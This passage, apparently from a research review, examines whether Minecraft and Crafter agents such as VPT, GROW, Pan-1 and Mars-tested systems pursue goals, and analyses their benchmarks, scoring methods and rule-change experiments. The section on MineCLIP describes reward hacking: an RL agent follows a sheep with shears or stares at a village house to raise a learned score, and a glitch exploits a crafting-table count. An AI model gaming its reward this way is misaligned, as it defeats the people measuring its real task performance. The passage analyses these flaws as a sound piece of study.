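The house-building recordings could not have taught all this by themselves. When Baker and colleagues trained a model on them from scratch, it did far worse than one that started from the foundation model. Stone tools appeared only when the foundation model had trained on the full 70,000 hours of video. The foundation model's free play stopped improving about a third of the way through its training, but later versions kept producing better results after further training on the house-building recordings, so the model was still learning something useful from the videos that didn't show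 in its free play.

This doesn't prove that the foundation model could already make stone tools and only lacked a goal that required them. It may instead have learned to recognise objects and handle menus well enough to pick up toolmaking quickly. The two datasets also differ in more than the players' aims. The house-building recordings include real key presses and come from the same version of the game as the tests, while the early-game videos have estimated key presses and the varied look of online video.

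The look of the game seems to affect what the model does. Baker and colleagues compared models with 71 million, 248 million and 500 million parameters, the largest trained for twice as many passes through the data as the other two. In free play the smallest did best and even made a few wooden tools, but after cloning on the house-building recordings the order reversed. The researchers suggest that the larger models had fitted too closely to visual quirks of online video, and that a little training on the test version of the game corrected this. If they are right, some of the foundation model's aimlessness came from trouble recognising what was on the screen.

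The 213-fold increase is also an odd sign of purpose. From a starting rate of 0.19 an hour, it comes to about 40 crafting tables an hour, seven times the human rate, though a person building a house needs only one. The model had become much better at making tables without learning when to stop. It may have kept repeating the opening of a house-building session long after it had a table. It may also have made tables in batches, since holding the shift key while crafting produces as many as the materials allow.

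### Later tests without a goal

Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer 4 tests included both cloned versions of VPT and two policies cloned from scratch on the parts of the paid players' recordings in which they completed one of Dreamer 4's training tasks. One of these two policies followed the prompt list, and the other, like VPT, had no task input. The table shows the percentage of hour-long games in which each agent obtained an item.

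| Item | VPT foundation model | VPT early-game model | Selected recordings, no task input | Selected recordings, with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 81.9 | 84.3 | 71.4 | 97.3 |
| Planks | 30.6 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 95.7 |
| Stick | 30.3 | 52.6 | 62.4 | 95.0 |
| Crafting table | 1.7 | 4.7 | 63.8 | 93.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 86.5 |
| Cobblestone | 4.8 | 6.9 | 32.0 | 83.9 |

The early-game model made sticks in 53% of games and rarely got further. An item in the inventory doesn't show that the agent worked towards it. Both VPT versions obtained cobblestone more often than a crafting table, but Hafner and colleagues attribute this to luck, such as finding cobblestone in a chest or having a monster explode nearby.

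The foundation model got sticks in 18 times as many games as it got a crafting table. An agent working toward a pickaxe would make a table about as often as it made sticks, because a pickaxe requires both. The model may have been copying players who already had a table, or the table may have been harder to make, since it takes four planks instead of two. Some of the sticks may also have come from breaking leaves.

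Hafner and colleagues found a crafting table in only 1.7% of the foundation model's games, which is hard to reconcile with Baker and colleagues' average of 0.19 tables per game. Both figures can be right if the few games with a table averaged about 11. The model could reach that number by crafting tables in batches, but the two teams may also have run it differently.

The policy trained on selected recordings shows that an agent can advance much further along the technology tree without being told what to do. It obtained logs less often than either VPT version, but about nine in ten of its games with logs also produced a crafting table, compared with one in 50 for the foundation model. Its training data contained little besides progress along the tree, so it had learned few other activities. It also had sharper images and the players' real key presses, and the experiment doesn't separate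 the effects of these advantages from those of the narrower data.

A more recent test, *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adds little. It ran the foundation model on 12 chains of Minecraft tasks, with written instructions the model could not receive. The model passed 4.1% of the stages. An agent that did nothing passed 1.5%, apparently because two chains begin with spotting coal that is already nearby. Each chain ran only two or three times and stopped at the first failure, and the model had at most 400 steps, or 20 seconds, to collect a log. In Hafner and colleagues' games, it took nine minutes on average to collect its first log, so its low score may reflect slowness as much as lack of direction.

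### Steering with captions

Players sometimes say what they are about to do, and about 17,000 hours of the videos had captions. Baker and colleagues trained a smaller version of the foundation model with these captions as an extra input. They then gave it sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds" and ran 1,000 five-minute games with each one.

The model travelled farther when given sentences about exploring or finding water, and it collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentences named them. It did not gather more flowers or hunt more when the sentences mentioned those activities, and the researchers saw no convincing sign that "I'm going to make a house" led to building.

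The model's most informative failure was in crafting. The researchers gave it materials and an open crafting window, then told it what to make, but the instruction had no significant effect. If the model had the materials for a stone pickaxe and the researchers asked for a wooden one, it often made the stone one, as players with those materials usually would. One would expect this of a learned routine. But the captions used in training may also have been too poor for the model to learn from, since each covered about 30 seconds of play and people often talk about something else while they craft.

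Better training makes VPT easier to direct. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes an agent built on VPT that follows short written instructions. With a suitable instruction, it collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as the early-game model did without instructions. Digging dirt takes little skill, so the dirt figure probably reflects mostly how rarely the uninstructed model dug any.

### No goal, competing goals or too little skill

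The foundation model may have learned nothing that works as a goal. It would then do whatever usually follows the current picture, and its hunting and crafting would copy what people did without their reasons for doing it. The sticks without tables and the unwanted stone pickaxes fit this account well.

The model may instead have learned many of the players' aims, without anything to keep it pursuing one of them. That would explain why a caption can shift it towards collecting wood or seeds, and why narrower training data helps so much. But narrower data would also help a model without aims, because players in those recordings more often make a crafting table after making planks.

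Lack of skill must explain part of the result, because the model took a long time to get a log and improved substantially after training on the test version of the game. Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for the early-game model, which made planks in 65% of games but a table in 5%, even though both recipes use the same small crafting grid.

The published free-play rates can't show whether the model lacks the skill to make an item or doesn't try, because they count only what it obtained, not what it attempted. A model that tries to make a table 20 times and puts the planks in the wrong squares gets the same score as one that never tries. Researchers could tell these cases apart by recording what the model does whenever it has four planks and its inventory open. Repeated failed attempts to make a table would suggest a lack of skill.

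It is harder to tell whether the model has competing goals or no goal. One could interrupt it halfway through a project, for instance with a zombie, and see whether it returns to the project. The comparison would be a copy placed in the same scene with the same items but no memory of having started. If the interrupted model returned to the project more often than the copy took it up, something beyond the current frame would be guiding it. Even then, it might be copying players who went back to work after a fight, so the interruption would have to be one that the training videos rarely show.

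## Benchmark tests: new crafting targets and creative tasks

Researchers must tell an agent what its target is before they can test it on a new one. Captions steered VPT towards a few simple activities, but not particular crafted items. Later agents take the target as an extra input to the policy. This input can be a written instruction, a video of someone doing the task, a picture of the finished result, or a label from a fixed set, as in Dreamer 4.

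Without this input, a policy has little information to act on. *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon* (Cai, 2023) compared Minecraft with Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and found that Minecraft scenes are much harder to tell apart by task.

The form of the target also affects how much the agent has to work out for itself. The instruction "Make a bucket" and a picture of a finished wall both specify a result but no steps. A video can show the whole procedure, in which case the person who recorded it has already chosen the order of the steps. A label from a fixed set can only specify a task the agent was trained on.

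### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers often call a test task "unseen", which can mean at least four things.

| What is new | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Chopping a tree in a forest the agent has never visited | Skills that work in unfamiliar terrain |
| The wording | "Get some timber", after training on "chop a tree" | Some grasp of language |
| The item | A stone shovel, for an agent that already makes other tools and has the materials | A general skill that it can direct at a new item |
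| The chain of steps | A bucket from an empty inventory, when nobody has shown or rewarded the route | A way to work out which items the bucket requires and in what order to get them |

Every VPT and DreamerV3 attempt took place in a new world. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to an agent trained by RL on many tasks, which then handled unseen worlds without further training. An agent following a learned routine triggered by trees and rocks would also pass this test.

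A new item is a better test because the agent has to base its actions on the target. Only a new chain of steps requires it to choose intermediate steps because they lead to the goal. A bucket requires a new chain only if the agent starts without the iron ingots. If it starts with three ingots beside a crafting table, the bucket is only a new item.

### MineDojo and the problem of scoring

MineDojo, released in 2022, gave researchers thousands of Minecraft tasks and a collection of videos, wiki pages and forum discussions for agents to learn from. Software can check whether an agent has completed a programmatic task, such as hunting a sheep with a diamond sword. It can't do this for the 1,560 creative tasks, which include building a life-sized replica of your house and making a working calculator out of redstone, Minecraft's equivalent of electrical wiring. MineDojo also set some distant goals,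 which its developers called moonshots, such as starting with nothing in a new world and defeating the Ender Dragon.

Killing the dragon is easier to score than building a house, because the game records the dragon's death but doesn't record when a house is finished. Two good houses may also have almost nothing in common, and people don't fully agree when they judge creative tasks. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) had expert players rate videos of agents and people doing tasks. Different players' ratings of the same video correlated at 0.83 for progress on the task, but 0.69 for creativity.

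Zheng and colleagues also found faults in the task list. Two separately numbered creative tasks have the same goal, a Nether portal, which is the gateway to another dimension of the game. In another task, the player must design and build a transport system for a city, which would be extremely hard even for a person.

MineDojo's answer to the scoring problem was MineCLIP, a network that scores how well a video matches a sentence. Its developers trained it on Minecraft videos from the web and the captions that went with them. MineCLIP turns the video into a list of numbers, v, and the sentence into another, t. The score depends on how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

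similarity = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

The developers used this score as a reward for reinforcement learning. An agent told to shear a sheep earned more reward when its recent view looked like a video that people would describe as sheep shearing. The agent could learn various tasks this way without a hand-written reward for each intermediate step.

RL reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior that doesn't complete the task. An agent could follow a sheep around with shears in its hand, because videos of shearing look like that for much of their length. If told to build a house, it could walk to a village and look at a house there. The recipe-book glitch that Dharna and colleagues describe shows that agents can exploit even a plain count of crafting tables, and a learned score gives them many more ways to do so.

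Zheng and colleagues took 236 pairs of videos and checked whether MineCLIP gave the higher score to the one that the expert players had preferred. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false picks and missed ones, was 34.6. Guessing would give about 50 if either video were equally likely to be the better one. MineCLIP scored 73 on mining, 44 on crafting, 11 on survival and 0 on exploration, though the extreme figures are unreliable because each category had so few pairs. Still, an agent trained to maximise MineCLIP's score could get worse at exploration by human standards while its reward went up.

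Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* that researchers can't realistically write a reward for every open-ended task. They trained another video-and-text model, CLIP4MC, to work as a reward. A better model leaves fewer errors for an agent to exploit, but the agent still learns to maximize an estimate of its success at the task.

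### STEVE-1 and GROOT

STEVE-1 uses MineCLIP for a safer purpose, to describe targets. Its developers started with VPT and recordings of play, and used a method called hindsight relabelling. When a player in a recording dug up some dirt, for example, they gave the policy MineCLIP's code for the digging as the target for the moments leading up to it. They then used behavioural cloning to train the policy to predict the player's actions. The player may have had another plan, but the recording is still a correct example of how to end up digging dirt.

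A second network learned to turn a written instruction into the kind of code MineCLIP would give a matching video. The recordings supply their own targets, so people had to label very little, and training cost only $60 in computing.

GROOT takes a video as its goal. An encoder network compresses the video into a code that should capture what the player was trying to do, and the policy uses that code to guide its play in its own world. The GROOT paper also reports that the agent can combine goals.

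STEVE-1 and GROOT both respond well to simple targets. Zheng and colleagues scored progress on each task from 0 to 1. STEVE-1 scored 0.95 for collecting grass and 0.85 for dirt, compared with 0.50 and 0.30 for a cloned version of VPT that received no instructions. GROOT scored 0.81 for mining diamond ore, compared with 0.30 for the same version of VPT.

### MCU's short tasks

Zheng and colleagues built MCU (Minecraft Universe) to replace older benchmarks like MineDojo. It contains 3,452 atomic tasks in 11 categories, such as mining stone or crafting a cake. An atomic task specifies only the goal, so the same task can take place in the rain or with a different tool. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, writes the starting conditions, and the game's software checks that they run.

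The starting conditions usually include everything the agent needs. For mining diamonds, they can include an iron pickaxe and nearby diamond ore, which the researchers say is to "eliminate preparatory subtasks". For crafting, the researchers instruct GPT-4o to provide more material than the recipe requires, because it sometimes gets the quantities wrong. This is a sensible way to test one skill at a time, but it removes nearly all of the chain of steps that made the diamond task interesting.

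GPT-4o then judges the result. It first writes criteria for six aspects of performance, including progress, efficiency and error correction, and then looks at every 30th frame of a video of the attempt. Zheng and colleagues report 91.5% agreement with human judgments. This figure is the average of six F1 scores, one for each aspect, on pairs of videos where people had a clear preference. The F1 score for task progress, the aspect closest to ordinary success, is 84.0. When GPT-4o rated single videos, its progress scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, close to the 0.83 between human raters.

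GPT-4o is a much better judge than MineCLIP, but it is weakest on crafting, with an F1 score of 62. It receives one frame in every 30, or one every 1.5 seconds, so it may miss important clicks. Two smaller models judged crafting better, with F1 scores of 80 and 73.

Zheng and colleagues tested four agents on 30 atomic tasks and five combined ones. The table shows average progress, calculated from their scores for individual tasks.

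| Agent | Form of instruction | Mining | Crafting | All 30 atomic tasks | Five combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT | Video | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| STEVE-1 | Text | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| VPT, cloning only | None | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| VPT after RL | None | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Zheng and colleagues report averages of 0.23 for GROOT and 0.13 for STEVE-1 on the combined tasks, but these don't match the five individual scores printed beside them. Both agents did worse on combined tasks than on atomic ones, whether judged by the printed averages or the individual scores.

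The crafting scores are surprising because VPT after RL received no information about which item the researchers wanted, yet it scored almost as well as STEVE-1 and better than GROOT. It scored 0.62 for crafting a clock. The progress score gives credit for partial results, so an agent that habitually opens crafting tables probably gets some credit whatever the task. A crafting score of around 0.5 is therefore poor evidence that an agent followed an instruction.

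Partial credit also hides the effect of adding steps. STEVE-1 and GROOT both scored 0.45 for making a crafting table, whether they were given the wood or had to gather it. A person would find the longer version harder, but it also gives credit for chopping trees, which both agents do well. VPT after RL scored 0.90 on the longer version, the highest score of any agent on a combined task, because it begins every game by making a crafting table from scratch. It scored zero for tilling soil and planting seeds, and zero for dyeing and shearing a sheep. No agent scored above 0.30 on the sheep task, though it combines only two short actions.

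A familiar task can become difficult when its surroundings change. Zheng and colleagues tested GROOT on simple and hard versions of six tasks, ten times each. Its average progress fell from 0.50 on the simple versions to 0.36 on the hard ones. When the task was to sleep in a bed, GROOT scored 0.85 in the simple version, where the bed is in front of the agent on an empty plain. It scored 0.50 in the hard version, where the agent and the bed are inside a house, because it sometimes opened a chest or walked out of the house instead. The effect varied by task, and GROOT did no worse on the hard version of mining iron ore.

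### GROW and tasks left out of RL

*GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for transfer to new items. Its agent is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, a network that takes both pictures and text as input. The agent chooses key presses and mouse movements based on the screen image and an instruction such as "mine gold ore".

The researchers trained it by imitation and then by RL on eight tasks: mining diorite and birch logs, crafting a furnace and an iron pickaxe, cooking pork, smelting gold, and killing a skeleton and a blaze (a fiery monster). They then tested it on more than 800 MCU tasks in different worlds.

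The RL method compares attempts with one another instead of training a critic. The agent makes eight attempts at a task. An action t steps into a successful attempt of H steps receives

r = γᴴ⁻ᵗ

while every action in a failed attempt receives 0. The method subtracts the group's average from each value and divides by the group's standard deviation. Actions above the average become more probable and the others less so. Because γ is 0.995, an action 200 steps before success, or ten seconds, still receives 0.37 of the full reward.

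The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after RL.

| Kind of task | Trained in RL: before | After | Left out of RL: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and mining blocks | 35.0 | 90.0 | 41.9 | 59.2 |
| Crafting and smelting in menus | 10.0 | 92.5 | 21.3 | 68.2 |
| Combat | 45.0 | 85.0 | 19.8 | 47.5 |

These figures measure completed tasks, so they are easier to interpret than MCU's progress scores. Success rates more than tripled on menu tasks that RL never rewarded. The older agents rarely crafted what was requested. Wu and colleagues list success rates of 3.2% for STEVE-1 and 0.8% for VPT on the full set of menu tasks.

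The researchers asked the agent for a cake after filling its inventory and recipe book with irrelevant items. It succeeded in 2% of attempts before RL and 50% afterwards, though none of the eight training tasks involved a cake. RL had evidently improved a more general skill than making furnaces and pickaxes.

The agent may still have seen the tasks left out of RL during its earlier imitation training. Wu and colleagues built the imitation data from the VPT project's recordings of human players. Whenever a player gained an item or made a kill, they labelled the preceding stretch of play with the matching instruction, such as "mine iron ore". They cut back the most common tasks, since mining stone made up 39% of the data, but they don't report withholding any task from this stage. The agent may therefore have seen labelled examples for any item that the players made. Before RL, it could already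 do some of these tasks, with a 21.3% success rate in menus.

So the table shows that practice on a few tasks strengthens skills the agent can use on many others, but not how well the agent does on an item absent from all its training. To measure that, the researchers could remove every recording of, say, buckets and clocks before the imitation stage and then report the results for those items separately.

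Minecraft's recipe book also makes new items easier to craft. It displays the items a player can make, and clicking on one puts the materials into the right squares. An agent that has learned to search the book for a furnace can make a stone shovel by recognising a different picture, without knowing the recipe. Searching the book is still a useful general skill. Wu and colleagues show the agent opening a crafting table and paging through the book until it finds the shovel.

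The tasks are also short. GROW's agent took an average of 128 steps for mining, 248 for menus and 172 for combat, which is between six and 12 seconds of play. Even so, success in menus rose from 34.9% to 68.4% when training used a longer time horizon, with a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.9. A factor of 0.9 cuts a reward to about a third of its value after half a second, so the agent gets little credit for earlier steps such as opening the right menu.

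Two of the harder tests come closer to the pursuit of a goal. In one, the agent had to kill a witch that began out of sight, so it had to turn around, find her and keep chasing her as she moved away. GROW's agent succeeded in half its attempts, while the same model before RL and another agent, JARVIS-VLA, always failed. But the agent could see the instruction throughout, so it didn't have to remember its target.

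In the other, it had to mine obsidian with an iron pickaxe, and it succeeded in 63.3% of attempts by holding its aim on one block for a long time. In the ordinary game, obsidian broken with an iron pickaxe yields nothing, so a player who wanted obsidian would first find diamonds to make a better pickaxe. Because the benchmark tests actions separately from their uses, the task rewards persistence in an action that would be pointless in a real sequence of steps toward an item.

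Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent mainly performs atomic tasks and has no memory module for longer ones.

### JARVIS-VLA, SIMA 2 and Pan-1

JARVIS-VLA, another 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, learned in stages without RL. GROW borrowed its idea of teaching a model about Minecraft before teaching it to act, with tens of thousands of questions about images and over 200,000 exercises in locating objects. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, JARVIS-VLA completed 30.0% of mining tasks, 25.1% of menu tasks and 18.5% of combat tasks. It made the cake in 40% of attempts, close to GROW's 50%, so imitation can produce some of the same ability to pick out an item.

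Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays many three-dimensional games using the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* mentions that SIMA 2's developers also tested it on held-out Minecraft tasks. It would be striking if skills from other games carried over to Minecraft, but success would be evidence of planning only on tasks whose prerequisites SIMA 2 had to work out for itself.

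Pan-1, from the robotics company Pantograph, takes its targets as pictures. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes training with hindsight relabelling on a very large scale, where a later frame of a video becomes the goal for the earlier part. The model learns to estimate roughly how likely the goal frame is to appear later, and to predict the next frame for a player who is heading towards it. Neither task requires knowing which keys the player pressed. The model then learns to play from a smaller set of recordings that include actions. VPT's developers instead filled in the missing actions before they trained the policy.

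The largest version has 4 billion parameters, and Alex, one of Pantograph's founders, wrote in an online discussion that it was trained on about 500,000 hours of video. That is about seven times as much as VPT's filtered footage. The Pantograph model's test goals include extending a cobblestone wall, harvesting and replanting a crop, and getting out of snow. Pantograph reports that the model can fight monsters, search for particular objects and build structures on command, and that it wasn't trained specifically on any of the test goals.

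A picture is a demanding instruction because it shows the wall but not the order in which to place the blocks. Some goals also give the agent a tool suited to a different job, such as an axe when it has to add a wooden floor, or a pickaxe when it has to build something. A routine that starts digging whenever the agent holds a pickaxe would fail, so success would show that the goal picture can override a strong cue. But human builders constantly switch between tools and blocks, and the videos must contain many examples of this.

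The same caution applies to the rest of the list. Building a particular wall in a particular village is a new instance of a familiar task, and each of these goals is a fairly small change to what the agent can already see. Alex says the team made the test environments after training, "trying to find interesting things it can do". The team therefore couldn't have trained the model for them, but the examples may favour whatever the model turned out to do well. Alex also says the model is much less consistent than the scripted characters in ordinary games, though capable of more varied behaviour.

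### From new items to new chains

| Test | What is new | What is familiar or supplied |
|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 and GROOT on atomic tasks | World; wording or example video | Common activities; materials |
| MCU's hard versions | Surroundings | The task itself |
| MCU's combined tasks | Combination of steps | Sequences that people often play, in some cases |
| GROW's tasks outside RL | World; items and creatures not practised in RL | Labelled human examples; materials; recipe book |
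| Pan-1's goal pictures | Scene and exact result | Kinds of activity shown in the videos |
| Defeating the Ender Dragon | World; a chain that the agents had to organise themselves | Knowledge of the game from text |

The results before the last row still count against the simplest version of the learned-routine reading. GROW's agent can make a shovel or a cake at the same crafting table depending on the instruction, so its behaviour depends on the target as well as on what it sees. It can also use practice with one item to make another. VPT and DreamerV3 gave no evidence of either ability because neither could receive a target.

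Skill at short tasks is arguably most of what goal pursuit requires, since a long chain is a series of short tasks. Better skills do make long chains easier to finish. GROW completed about 68% of the menu tasks it had not practised in RL. An agent with that success rate on each of 11 steps, and no retries, would finish the chain in only 0.68¹¹, or 1.4%, of attempts. At 92.5%, GROW's rate on the menu tasks it had practised, the agent would finish 42%. Many failures on long tasks may therefore come from weak skills, so an agent that fails one may still have chosen the right steps.

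But the calculation assumes that the 11 steps have already been chosen. In most current systems, a language model chooses them. *MoEC* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the language model plans and a trained controller carries out each subgoal. Dreamer 4 uses a fixed list of prompts, which is a cruder substitute for a planner. A controller can become excellent at every item on such a list without learning why any of them is needed.

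Language models can put together a chain of steps to reach a goal. The four Gemini agents that beat Minecraft received one paragraph about their objective, with no strategy or assigned roles, and defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. About 21 hours in, one of them noticed that crystals on top of tall pillars were healing the dragon. It worked out that, without a pickaxe, the team could stack dirt to climb beside each pillar, punch the crystal, and dig back down by hand. This is weak evidence about policies like VPT, however, because the Gemini agents already knew about Minecraft from text and used a software library to walk and dig.

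The missing experiment would give a trained controller a new goal and leave the planning to it. Researchers could remove every recording in which a player makes a bucket, train the agent with GROW's method, and then ask for a bucket from an empty inventory, with no planner and no intermediate rewards. They would also need to check that the agent can make a bucket when it already has the ingots, and that it can get iron when asked for iron. If it passed both checks but never looked for iron to make the bucket, its skills would have transferred to the new item, but it would not have linked the steps needed to make one from scratch. A vision-language model may also have learned the recipe from text, so a stricter test would use an invented item and show the agent its recipe.

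## Intervention experiments: changed recipes, terrain and game rules

An invented item would test whether an agent can work out a sequence of steps that nobody has shown it. Researchers can get similar evidence by changing a rule the agent already relies on, much as experimenters stop a rat's lever from delivering food.

A learned routine triggered by trees and rock can succeed on any number of new maps, because a new map leaves the recipes unchanged. If the recipe changes, the routine stops working even though the same trees and rock still trigger it.

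### One altered recipe

Suppose an experimenter changes the stone pickaxe recipe to use three lumps of coal instead of three cobblestones. Coal is a convenient substitute because the agent can mine it with a wooden pickaxe and needs no new tool. The furnace still takes eight cobblestones, and nothing else changes.

At first, any agent trained in the ordinary game should mine cobblestone, go to its crafting table, put three cobblestones and two sticks in the usual squares, and get nothing.

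An agent following a routine should keep trying to craft the stone pickaxe with cobblestone, because the table, sticks and cobblestone that trigger the routine are still there. If it wanders off to dig, it comes back with more cobblestone. An agent that pursues subgoals flexibly should give up on cobblestone after some failures and try other materials. Once coal works, it should fetch coal the next time it needs a stone pickaxe, and collect eight cobblestones instead of 11.

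An agent can find the new recipe by luck, so its behavior after the first success matters most. With DreamerV3's controls, a single action makes a stone pickaxe whenever the inventory contains the right materials. An agent that happens to be carrying the three lumps of coal the new recipe needs can therefore make the pickaxe without detecting the change. A later trip to fetch coal would be much better evidence that it had noticed. The experimenter would also have to check that the agent can mine coal in the ordinary game.

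### Frozen policies, retraining and learning during play

Three different experiments go by the name of testing an agent under changed rules.

| Design | What can change as the agent plays | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Its memory of the current attempt | The policy copes with the new rules without further training |
| Retrained agent | The network's weights, over many attempts | The training method can learn the new rules |
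| Agent that learns during play | Memory or written notes, with fixed weights | The agent can discover new rules and use them |

A high score after retraining shows that the training process adapted, in Kenton and colleagues' terms, but not that the old policy was flexible. RL could build a routine around coal just as it built one around cobblestone.

A low score from a frozen policy is also hard to interpret. If the rules never changed during training, training didn't reward the policy for checking them. The policy might choose its steps flexibly within the ordinary rules and still fail when a recipe changes.

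A network with fixed weights can still learn during play if training has taught it to use its memory for this. The language models in the experiments below also have fixed weights, and whatever they learn is saved as text that they read later.

### How Mars changes the rules

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) alters the rules of Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. A Crafter world is a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and the agent sees only the nearest 63. The agent has 17 actions and 22 achievements to unlock, such as placing a table, killing a zombie and collecting a diamond. As in Minecraft, mining diamond requires an iron pickaxe, mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, and mining stone requires a wooden one.

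Mars makes three kinds of change. Terrain changes affect where materials lie and what happens to an agent that steps on them, so trees may grow beside sand and lava may be safe to cross. Survival changes affect creatures and food. For example, cows may attack the agent, or zombies may be good to eat. Dependency changes affect what the agent gets from mining something, which tool it needs, and what tables and furnaces are made of. In one world, mining stone yields diamonds and making a table requires two diamonds.

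The coal pickaxe could not occur in Mars, because Tang and colleagues did not change the raw materials of each tool, reasoning that players can tell what a tool is made of from names such as "stone pickaxe". They changed only whether the agent must stand near a furnace as well as a table to craft a tool. But the agent can face much the same problem one step earlier, when it needs wood for a pickaxe and can get it only by mining grass.

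A program checks that an agent can complete every achievement in each new world. Without this check, the random changes might produce a world where collecting wood requires a wooden pickaxe and making a wooden pickaxe requires wood, so even a flexible agent would fail.

An agent earns 1 point for each achievement and gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health. Tang and colleagues also report a score that gives more weight to difficult achievements:

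S = exp[ (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ] − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of attempts that unlock achievement i. Raising a success rate from 0% to 10% adds about 2.4 to the sum, while raising one from 90% to 100% adds only 0.1.

### The agents and their results

Tang and colleagues trained two RL algorithms, PPO and DreamerV3, separately in each altered world for 1 million steps, then tested each over 20 attempts. They also tested the DreamerV3 agent trained in ordinary Crafter on the altered worlds, without further training.

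Four other agents used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and had no training in any of these worlds. ReAct writes out its reasoning before it acts, and Reflexion also reviews its past mistakes. Skill Library saves plans that worked. Induction from Reflection (IfR), the researchers' own method, adds a list of general rules that the model infers from its play. Skill Library and IfR had five episodes to build up their notes, while ReAct and Reflexion could consult only a short stretch of recent play. All four received a written description of the screen. ReAct's instructions also warned that some rules differed from Minecraft's, a hint that DreamerV3 could not receive.

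The table shows average rewards.

| What changed | DreamerV3, frozen | DreamerV3, trained there | PPO, trained there | ReAct | Reflexion | Skill Library | IfR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Terrain | 5.3 | 9.3 | −0.1 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 8.6 | −0.6 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Dependencies | 3.0 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
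| Terrain and survival | 3.8 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Terrain and dependencies | 3.5 | 6.6 | −0.7 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Survival and dependencies | 2.2 | 9.6 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| All three | 1.2 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

PPO learned so little in ordinary Crafter that its other results can't tell us much about rule changes.

When the dependencies changed, the frozen DreamerV3 agent lost about three-quarters of its reward, and its weighted score fell from 14.2% to 3.4%. The version trained in the changed world earned a reward of 8.8 and a weighted score of 12.1%, so that world isn't much harder in itself, and a DreamerV3 network can learn to see and do what it requires. Evidently the frozen agent had learned a policy for Crafter's own rules and couldn't work out different ones during an attempt.

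The frozen agent's loss of reward doesn't quite show that it was repeating old recipes. It also lost more than half its reward when only the terrain changed and the recipes stayed the same. There, it may have stepped on ground that had become harmful, or failed to find ore in its usual place. Similar trouble could account for part of the loss in the other worlds. The published figures for the frozen agent are totals, so they don't show whether it kept trying to build a table from wood when wood no longer worked. A count of those attempts before and after the first failure would be more informative than the reward.

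The frozen agent also had little chance to learn. DreamerV3's memory covers only the current attempt, so a discovery in one attempt could not help in the next. Each DreamerV3 agent trained in a single world with one set of rules. Mars can generate many worlds, so researchers could train one policy across hundreds of them and then test it in a new one. This training would reward trying things out early and remembering the results. If the policy still failed, that would be stronger evidence that it cannot adapt to changed rules.

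### Finding a rule and acting on it

A language-model agent can come across a new rule and still not use it. Skill Library did worst when the dependencies changed, falling from 8.0 to 1.5, while ReAct, which saves no plans, earned 5.0. Tang and colleagues found one reason in the saved plans. In the altered world, wood came from grass. The agent had planned to get wood from a tree but mined some grass by accident and received wood, so it saved "mine the tree" as a plan that worked and then reused it.

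IfR was meant to avoid this by saving rules instead of plans. After five episodes, at most 68% of its rules were correct, and they covered at most 28% of the true rules. In one world, hitting a diamond with bare hands yielded coal. The agent rarely tried this because it had no iron pickaxe, which mining diamonds normally requires. When it mined a diamond by accident and got coal, it recorded that mining a diamond yields a diamond.

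Discovering the changed rules was only part of the difficulty. In the world with changes to both survival and dependencies, Tang and colleagues gave ReAct the full list of rules, and its reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9. ReAct earned 7.9 in ordinary Crafter when given that game's rules, so knowing the changed rules closed roughly half the gap. In another case, an agent correctly noted that a table requires two diamonds, then wrote a new plan to gather wood for it.

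Knowledge of the old rules can make an agent perform worse. When the researchers gave ReAct the ordinary Crafter rules in the world with changed dependencies, its reward dropped from 5.0 to 1.8. These agents' expectations came largely from text, while DreamerV3's came from its own play. Experimenters can therefore use the text-based agents' mistakes to decide what to look for in other agents, but not as evidence of how those agents behave.

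### WALL-E 2.0

In *WALL-E 2.0*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language-model agent act on what it had learned. The model predicts whether each action will succeed before the agent takes it. When a prediction is wrong, the model looks for a rule that would explain the result, such as "making a tool fails unless a table is nearby", and writes the rule as a short program. A pruning step keeps the rules that correct the most wrong predictions. If the agent later proposes an action that breaks one of these rules, the program rejects the action and suggests a change.

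A rule in code can override the model's old expectations, which addresses the failure of the agent that knew what a table required but went for wood anyway. In one example, an agent fails to mine iron with a stone pickaxe, learns the new requirement and switches to an iron pickaxe.

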